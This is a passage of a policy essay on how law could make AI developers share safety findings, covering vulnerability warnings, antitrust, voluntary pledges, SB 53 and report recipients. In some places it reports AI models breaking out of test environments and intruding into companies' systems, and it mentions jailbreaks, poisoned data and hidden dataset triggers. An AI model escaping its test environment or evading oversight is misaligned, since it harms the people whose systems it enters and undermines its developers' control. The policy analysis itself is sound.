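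Developers also decide what to write up. If researchers record three months of failed experiments only in a chat message ("this doesn't work"), there is no document to share. Researchers leave other traces, such as code and experiment logs, and a law could require developers to keep an index of their safety projects, including abandoned ones. An inspector could then ask for the missing write-ups. But an index would leave out small projects, and many useful negative results come from an afternoon's work.

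An outsider can't tell whether a developer has shared the safety research that matters. A company could publish twenty minor papers and withhold the one that would have helped its competitors. A legislature can avoid judging importance by requiring developers to share everything in a category, such as every successful attempt to bypass a monitoring system. I think this is a good reply, but legislators would have to know in advance which categories will matter, and readers would have to find the important result among hundreds of trivial ones.

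A fourth problem is that know-how is hard to convey in documents. A paper may describe a training method accurately but omit the setting that makes it work. Patent law addresses this problem by requiring applicants to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and courts can invalidate a patent that doesn't meet this requirement. But applicants accept that condition because they want the patent, and a developer that gained nothing from sharing would disclose as little as it could.

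Code is easier for others to use than a written description, and Anthropic has been releasing some of its evaluation tools. Compatibility can still be a problem. Anthropic's own team had to leave o3-pro out of the joint exercise because the model didn't work with the interface that the team's tools supported best.

Safety research overlaps with capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A company forced to share the next such method would be helping competitors improve their products, and might fund less of this research. A law could cover only the many safety findings with little commercial value, such as a demonstration that a monitor misses falsified logs. But someone would have to decide which findings qualify, and the developer,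 who knows the most about them, also has the strongest incentive to call everything commercial.

### Narrower duties that could work

The replies mostly work by shrinking the duty to something with a date and a defined subject. A legislature could start there.

One option is to require a developer that finds a vulnerability in other developers' models to warn them. Suppose a developer's testers find a paragraph of nonsense text that makes their model ignore its safety training, and it also works when they try it on two competitors' public models. A law could give the developer five days to tell both competitors. The competitors' server logs would contain the test requests, so the evidence wouldn't depend on the developer's records alone. However, a developer could avoid the duty by never trying its attacks on anyone else's model. A broader law could cover any attack of a listed type that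 works on the developer's own model, but the list would need constant updating.

Sharing threat information is largely voluntary in cybersecurity, a field with much more experience of such sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). Congress has extended the act only until 11 December 2026, and 35 business associations want another ten years. In July 2026 the White House also announced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for cybersecurity issues that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A similar body could receive warnings about flaws in the AI models themselves.

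A second candidate is a duty to share corrective measures with other developers after a reportable incident. The EU already makes developers report possible corrective measures to the authorities, so the extra step would be small. Within 30 days of its final report, the developer would send the other regulated developers a description of the cause and of what it changed. This is far more specific than GovAI's recommendation to ensure that the industry learns the lessons. The AI Office could detect omissions by comparing the description with the confidential report.

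The break-ins of 2026 show what such a duty might achieve. Anthropic's models got into three companies' systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Lau and colleagues. The tests dated back to April. If Anthropic had noticed the problem in the spring, and a law had required it to circulate the correction, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July. But because a duty to share a fix doesn't require other developers to adopt it, OpenAI might also have concluded that its environment was different and done nothing.

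Few countries have the systems needed to require developers to share safety research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Governments can also attach conditions to what they give or buy. Japan's act directs the government to promote shared use of large computing facilities and datasets. Suppose a team gets time on such a facility to test whether a training method reduces deception. The government could require the team to deposit its code and results, including negative ones, in a public archive within six months of the end of the award, a fixed date that research otherwise lacks. If the team didn't comply, the government could refuse it further computing time. The government could put the same condition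 on grants and withhold the last payment until it is met. But the richest developers don't need public grants or computers, so the condition would fall mainly on universities and small companies.

Those developers do sell to governments. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. The companies must also have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Covered companies would have to report their security measures with each bid, recertify them at least every 90 days, and notify the Defense Department within 72 hours of any "information, incident or development" that posed an acute national security risk.

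That wording could cover a research result. If a contractor's engineers discovered that someone had planted a hidden trigger in a dataset used to build the Pentagon's model, they would probably have to report it. The wording would not cover a general method for finding hidden triggers, however useful. A company can also decline to sell to the Pentagon, or fall out with it. Anthropic, for example, was absent from the agreements the department announced in May 2026.

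| Duty | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Proof of a breach | Sanction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a shared vulnerability | An attack works on another developer's public model | That developer, within 5 days | The other developer's server logs | Fine | Developers can avoid testing other companies' models |
| Pass on corrective measures | Final report on an incident | Other regulated developers, within 30 days | The confidential report | Fine | Excludes research unconnected to an incident |
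| Deposit publicly funded research | End of the grant or computing time | Public archive, within 6 months | The archive | Loss of payment or further awards | Rich developers don't need the support |
| Notify a government customer (S. 5601) | Acute national security risk | Defense Department, within 72 hours | The contractor's records | Potentially, loss of contracts | Covers only large suppliers |

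The first three are suggestions, with illustrative deadlines, and S. 5601 is a bill in committee.

### What competition law allows

Developers that share research with each other must also consider competition law, which in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to analyses in Lawfare and Just Security, fear of antitrust action deters developers from collaborating on safety. In a comment to the antitrust agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion in Lawfare that this fear may limit joint evaluations of unreleased models.

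The fear may be real, but it also gives developers a convenient reason not to cooperate. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. According to Business Today, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver, while OpenAI's policy chief said the companies could work together on safety without one.

Antitrust officials mostly agree with OpenAI. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements from September 2026. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate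 safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, developers could exchange model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques with fairly little antitrust risk. Discussing unreleased capabilities, training budgets or release dates would be riskier, because competitors could use this information to coordinate their business. Research that improves both safety and capabilities is harder to classify.

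A European case shows how a lawful collaboration can become unlawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that carmakers worked together on emissions-reducing technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could share a better monitoring method, but they shouldn't agree that none of them will go beyond it.

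Official guidance might reassure cautious lawyers. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) announced that the agencies would take comments until 21 May on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, which would build on guidelines from 2000. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether AI safety needed clearer guidance. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. But private plaintiffs could still sue, because guidance and letters don't bind them.

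Congress could give stronger protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would exempt good-faith exchanges of information or assistance about defined AI security risks. These include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, and models that escape oversight. "Assistance" includes software and personnel, so a company could help solve the know-how problem by lending an engineer instead of sending a paper. The exemption usually would not cover research on sycophancy.

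The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of the exchange, if any, served another purpose. That would be hard to prove if they shared a method that also improved their products. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers have added the bill to the annual defense bill. According to MeriTalk, the Senate had not begun to debate the defense bill by early November.

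The bill permits sharing but doesn't require it, so companies could still stay silent. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in a release from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

Mandatory sharing might cause fewer antitrust problems than voluntary sharing. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, and a developer that sends a finding to a regulator because a statute requires it hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor. The regulator could then pass the technical details to other developers without disclosing the release plans.

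## Do voluntary promises to share hold, and can law make them binding?

Developers have promised to share much that the law does not require. They have mostly published the documents they promised, such as safety frameworks and model reports, although some came late or committed the company to little. Outsiders cannot check whether developers keep their promises to share findings with each other. A law can make a promise binding, but under SB 53 the developer still writes the promise and can change it.

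### What developers have promised since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In one they agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The words "work toward" make this a duty to try. In another they agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on each significant new model they released. That promise is much closer to an enforceable duty, because a release has a date and anyone can check whether a report exists.

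At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They promised to still share the sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company decides what is proportionate, whom to trust and what is appropriate, so the sharing clause has the same defects as the vague corporate promise rewritten earlier. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, and this promise led to documents that outsiders could read.

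The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a narrower agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws**, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards.
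- **Threats**, such as the people trying to steal or manipulate a model and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to design evaluations, improve defences or plan for incidents. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

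This agreement is far more precise than the promises of 2023 and 2024, but its precise terms limit what members may share and how they may use it. The Forum does not describe any finding that a member must share. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but does not name any. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were all members when their models broke out of test environments in 2026, and the public cannot tell whether any of them used the agreement to warn the others.

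President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the most recent promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have the team and auditor report to a committee of independent board members that oversees the process. None of these four commitments includes sending findings to the government, the public or another developer. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which might lead to some sharing.

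| Promise | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023, sharing | None | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards | Companies and governments | None | No |
| White House 2023, model reports | Significant new public release | Capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations | The public | None in days | Yes, if the report is missing |
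| Seoul 2024, sharing | None | Details too sensitive to publish | "Trusted actors", including home governments | None | No |
| Frontier Model Forum 2025 | None made public | Three categories of information | Other members | None made public | No |
| White House accord 2026 | Training and deployment of frontier models | Reports from the internal team and the auditor | The company's own board committee | First dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | Only whether the team, auditor and committee exist |

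None of these promises lets an outside body penalize a developer for breaking it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord has become somewhat easier to check since then. On 3 December officials and the signatories set some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date. From 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal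 would be informative. It will be much harder to learn what the auditor found or whether the audit was any good, since the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

The government sometimes keeps the terms of a promise secret. The executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for government review of new models. In September a group of advocates asked the President to release the framework, writing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that it "must be public". If the terms of a voluntary arrangement are secret, outsiders cannot list what a company was supposed to do or show that it failed to do it.

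### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep its information exchange separate from the reporting duties in state and European law. Companies will tell competitors less about flaws if doing so means they must also file a report with a regulator. The Forum also argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and warning signs better than compulsory reports, because broad reporting duties would hide the serious cases among minor ones.

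The argument is persuasive where sharing itself would create the duty. If a law required developers to report any weakness they had discussed with another developer, the easiest way to comply would be to stop the discussions.

It is much weaker when the duty arises from an event. A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital network must report the break-in under the EU Code whether or not it tells the Forum. Telling the Forum only makes an unreported break-in more likely to come to light. A developer could reasonably want protection for candid discussion of its mistakes, but protecting it from the discovery of a breach would weaken the reporting rules. Legislators could protect candid discussion without weakening those rules by tying the duty to the event and barring regulators from using a company's messages to the Forum as evidence against it, since regulators could still prove the event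 from logs.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public conduct of 16 companies using a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

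The method gives credit only for what companies disclose. A company would get no credit for privately warning a competitor about a dangerous capability, but it might score well by publishing a polished account of modest efforts. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whether companies share findings in private.

Two broader indexes also found weak disclosure. The average score in the 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index covers training data and business practices as well as safety. Its compilers had changed some of the questions, so the drop may be partly due to a harder test. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, and none received higher than a C+ overall.

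The most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looks at what companies promise. It scores the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

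Those totals look terrible, but the standard is demanding. The industries behind it have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the twelve, for every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
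| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap in the last column is harder for the companies to explain. At least one competitor has already committed to each practice, so closing the gap doesn't require inventing a new method. The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions, who audits them and what the company discloses. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

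Whether a promise can bind depends more on the wording of the frameworks than on the totals. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often use unmeasurable words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had kept such commitments. The scores reflect the researchers' own judgment of what each document contains, so a company with careful staff but a thin framework would score badly.

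### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a new model and its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later, and experts told TechCrunch that it left out important safety details. Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

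Google had promised in 2023 to report on significant public releases. The dispute about timing was over what counted as one, which nobody had the authority to decide. Google thought an experimental version didn't count, while its critics thought a model counted if the public could use it.

SB 53 mostly removes this ambiguity for models it covers, because its definition of deployment doesn't depend on what the developer calls the release. The obvious defence would be the exception for evaluation, but a company would have to argue that ordinary users of a public chatbot were primarily its testers, which seems unlikely to persuade a court.

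### Breaking your own framework

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding and requires the developer to review it every year. The framework must cover topics such as risk thresholds, outside evaluators, cybersecurity and the response to critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to cover sharing findings with other developers, so a framework includes that promise only if the company chooses to add it.

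Within weeks of the law taking effect, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

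OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

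The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that even if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, which weakens its position. It relies instead on tests that it believes are reasonable substitutes. A prosecutor would therefore have to win two arguments, one about what the framework means and another about what the model can do. The second would probably depend on competing expert testimony.

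A court could resolve the ambiguity in either direction. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote its own framework. But judges also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that punish people, and a company could argue that it deserves fair warning before being fined. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the dispute produced no public answer.

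Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and don't violate it. That is a fair summary of how little the law demands, but even this duty changed what critics could argue. They could accuse Google only of breaking its word, whereas in OpenAI's case they could cite a statute and an official with the power to sue.

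### Signing the EU Code

The EU Code gives a company less freedom over what its framework contains, because signatories must send the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk. The Commission has said it will supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code, so once a company signs the voluntary Code, it becomes the standard for judging that company under the AI Act.

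The Code also sets recipients and deadlines for sharing that a company would rarely choose for itself, such as sending a regulator unredacted evaluation results by the day of release. A company that signs accepts all of these requirements, including those it would have left out of its own framework. It can avoid them only by staying outside the Code, as Meta has.

### Promises as advertising

A company that advertises a level of safety it doesn't provide may break consumer protection law, even if no AI statute applies. Under long-standing Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

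The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their privacy policies. Companies write these policies about their own conduct, as they do safety frameworks. In 1998 the FTC charged GeoCities, a web-hosting company, with misrepresenting how it used its members' personal information. Many such cases end in a settlement order, which binds the company much more tightly than the original promise did. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

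The same approach could give the White House accord some legal force. If a signatory tells its customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls, and no auditor has, the FTC can prove the statement false. It is less clear that the FTC would act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading the government's "Super Intelligence Force", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the administration prefers companies to police themselves.

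States have similar laws, and California has used its own against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack on Hugging Face and strengthened its safeguards.

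The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The state can sue under it without showing that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It can also rely on statements from blog posts and marketing, which would be harder to use in an SB 53 claim about the framework.

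The Florida Attorney General has brought a related claim under the state's deceptive practices law, accusing OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a suit in Hawaii whose plaintiff asks for a pause until OpenAI carries out the safety framework it published and restores an earlier pledge to spend 20 percent of resources on alignment and safety research. A private plaintiff trying to enforce a general research pledge has a harder case than a state that can point to a false statement.

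Deception law is seriously limited as a way to make developers share safety findings, because a company that never promises to share them doesn't violate it unless its silence makes another statement misleading. Courts also tend to treat vague claims, such as "we take safety seriously", as statements no reasonable person would rely on. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less or using vaguer language.

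### Do binding promises become vaguer?

The obvious objection to making promises binding is that companies will respond by wording them vaguely. Under SB 53, a company runs a real risk of a fine if it breaks a promise with a deadline, but little risk if it promised only to act "as appropriate", so its lawyers have good reason to prefer the second wording.

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed were already full of discretionary language in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. The researchers also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. The threat of a fine under SB 53 may give companies a reason to stay vague, but it cannot be the original cause of the vagueness.

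Two changes in early 2026 fit the objection better, at least in their timing:

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Position in February 2026 | The developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, on the Midas Project's reading | Extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | The original wording was ambiguous |
| Anthropic | Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | A company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones |

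Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor covered it in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). The company's reason was competition, which would apply with or without SB 53. A developer that fears falling behind would want to drop a promise to pause even if the state could not fine it for breaking that promise. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to test, since "significant lead" depends on what competitors have built but not yet released. Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could fall across the industry when companies measure their own risk against that of competitors.

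Anthropic's rewritten policy loosened a promise about what the company would do, but it gives more prominence to promises about what the company would disclose, because it is built around published roadmaps and risk reports. Other developers could plausibly move in the same direction, since publishing a report is much less burdensome than stopping a training run, and a company can be fairly sure of managing it.

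The evidence is too limited to show that SB 53 made frameworks vaguer. Two companies changed or reinterpreted their commitments within two months of the law taking effect, but both had other motives. A proper test would compare successive versions of every large developer's framework and count the sentences in each that include a date, a number or a named recipient.

SB 53 does make such changes easier to see. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Many of the earlier revisions lacked such an explanation. But a developer could still weaken a commitment, release a model the next day that would have broken the original version, and wait until the end of the 30 days to explain the change.

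Legislators could close that gap by requiring developers to publish any weaker commitment 30 days before it takes effect, which would give safety researchers and officials time to object before the release. They could also require every framework to name who will receive warnings about dangerous flaws and set a deadline for sending them, while letting the company choose the number of days. A company could still choose 90 days, but the public could compare that with competitors' shorter deadlines, and an attorney general could check whether the company met it.

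## Who should receive which finding?

Like the earlier promise about "relevant parties", a promise to warn "relevant stakeholders" is defective because it lets the developer decide who is relevant. If its engineers find a way to make a model write working malware, the stakeholders could be the government, the developer's competitors, the banks that build on the model, or everyone who owns a computer.

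The Frontier Model Forum warns that open-ended mandates produce too many minor reports and can leave some recipients without the finding they most need, because nobody has the job of receiving it. That failure is also hard to prove, because an investigator can't ask every possible stakeholder whether a report arrived, as they could with a single office.

### What each recipient can do

A law therefore has to name a recipient, and the right one depends on what has to happen next.

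| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs to know | If it learns too much | If it learns too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office | Warn hospitals and utilities; coordinate police and other agencies | Where the harm is, how it could spread, whom to call at the developer | It holds technical secrets that it can't use and might leak | The emergency is over |
| Regulator | Demand records, order changes, seek fines | Dates, causes, failed safeguards | Developers write guarded reports | Logs have disappeared |
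| Government testing institute | Repeat the test and judge whether the finding is real | The model, test questions, transcripts, scoring | Its files become a target for spies | The model is already in use |
| Other developers | Check their own models for the same flaw | The type of attack, the cause, the fix | They copy a capability or learn a rival's plans | They have released a model with the flaw |
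| Companies that build on the model | Switch off a feature, install a fix, warn customers | Affected versions and a workaround | A secret sent to thousands of firms leaks | Their customers have been at risk for weeks |
| Affected third party | Change passwords, look for stolen data, save evidence | Times, accounts and files involved | News spreads of a hole that other targets haven't closed | The intruder has had longer to do damage |
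| The public | Stop using a product; put pressure on the company or on legislators | The type of danger, its severity, the company's response | Nobody can take the information back | People have relied on false assurances |

The affected third party usually has the most urgent need for a finding and needs the least detail. The owner of a hacked server can act on one page of facts, without knowing how the model was trained.

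Regulators and testing institutes both need technical detail, but developers have more to fear from a regulator. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter point out, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy, that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. A developer can show the institute an embarrassing result with less risk of a fine, but the institute can't order the developer to fix anything.

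### Different versions for different readers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers send different parts of what they know to different recipients, which they call differential disclosure. They sort the information into three categories:

- **Development and deployment:** current and upcoming training runs, computing power, data, training methods and uses. Only government bodies receive this.
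- **Risks and harms:** evaluation results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities. Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts receive this.
- **Mitigations:** safeguards, alignment methods and security practices, including cases where they failed. These go to the same three groups.

An incident report sent to a competitor would describe what the model did but not its architecture, data or training. Reports to developers and experts could also omit the company's name, which the government would still see. A developer could even tell only some agencies about a dangerous capability.

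Kolt and colleagues set conditions for receiving any information. A government body needs the security to protect the information, the expertise to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. Experts need secure systems, knowledge of a relevant field and a habit of looking for weaknesses. Developers would receive information only if they also contribute it.

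Reciprocity discourages companies from taking findings without sharing their own. This makes sense for research and general lessons, but much less for urgent warnings, because if a company outside the scheme has the same flaw in its model, its users are also in danger.

The division between categories also protects less than it appears to. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since an alignment technique can be both a capability and a safeguard. A more serious problem is that, in their own biosecurity examples, the more dangerous result is shared more widely. Results from a test of general biology skills, such as designing experiments, go only to the government, while results from a test of whether a model can explain how to obtain a pandemic pathogen also go to competitors and outside experts. The division mostly protects trade secrets, and information about weapons should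 be divided differently.

This scheme doesn't include downstream companies, victims or the public as recipients, and it doesn't settle when developers must disclose. Kolt and colleagues ask whether disclosure should be due on a set date or when a model reaches a certain capability, and note that a capability threshold may be harder to define.

They do suggest a sanction that could work without a statute. Developers would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Someone would have to judge good faith, but a company that stopped sharing would at least risk losing money.

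### Sharing before a model exists

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could share at that stage, publicly or only with trusted actors:

- when training will start and end, and how much computing power it will use;
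- what the training data contains, for example biological sequences;
- how capable the developer expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how the developer will monitor the model during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them;
- what security protects the project;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

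For several of these, Belfield says only that the benefit to society has to be weighed against the commercial cost, so his list doesn't settle who should receive each finding. He is more definite about security, where the public could learn whether a company considers its security sufficient, while the government learns the actual measures. He also sees little reason to keep the testers' names secret, because companies usually publish them after training.

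A recipient could use this list to check a developer's claims before there is a model to test. Training time, computing power and the amount of data should be roughly proportional to the capability the developer predicts. If a company reports an enormous training run but expects a mediocre model, an official has grounds to ask why.

Most of these items would make reasonable legal duties, because the developer must already know them to plan the run, and contracts and computing records would confirm many of them. The predicted capability is different, because an honest forecast can be wrong. The EU Code already requires similar forecasts. Signatories must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they must notify the AI Office of the framework.

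### Which offices the laws chose

The state laws and the EU Code send incident reports to four rather different kinds of office.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
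| Main strength | Emergency response | Rulemaking and supervision | Emergency response and enforcement | Supervision of general-purpose models |
| Must the developer tell the victim? | No | No | No | No |
| Must it tell other developers? | No | No | No | No |

In Illinois, the official who can sue a developer receives the report directly. In California, the attorney general enforces the act, but the developer's report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no express duty to forward it. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general.

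All three states must set up a mechanism for the public to report incidents, so a victim, such as the owner of a hacked server, could file a report. However, the offices "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A victim may also not know that an AI model was responsible, or which developer made it.

### How far a report can travel

Under SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reporting section in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the state senate received in May, lists the same recipients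 and requires the same consideration of risks.

Both lists omit other developers, private victims and foreign governments. If a Californian company's model attacked a port in Rotterdam, SB 53 wouldn't expressly authorise the state to send the report to the Dutch authorities. The New York State Senate's text is broader, because it allows transmission to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator but wouldn't include a private company. None of the three acts obliges an office to forward a report to anyone outside it, however urgent the report is.

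The three states also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which otherwise let anyone request government documents. New York extends its exemption to copies that its office sends to other government bodies. A state can't exempt copies held by federal agencies, which must follow the federal Freedom of Information Act and its exceptions.

These exemptions make developers more willing to write frankly, and they keep dangerous details away from people who would misuse them. But they cover the whole report, including the short summary of what happened, which would often be harmless to publish. They let an office refuse a request for the report, but they don't by themselves stop an official from describing the incident to the press, though other secrecy laws might.

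The office must send the legislature and the governor an annual "anonymized and aggregated" summary, but it might share nothing else. California's duty starts on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's first summary is due by 1 January 2029 under the May text. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might therefore not appear in a summary for almost two years.

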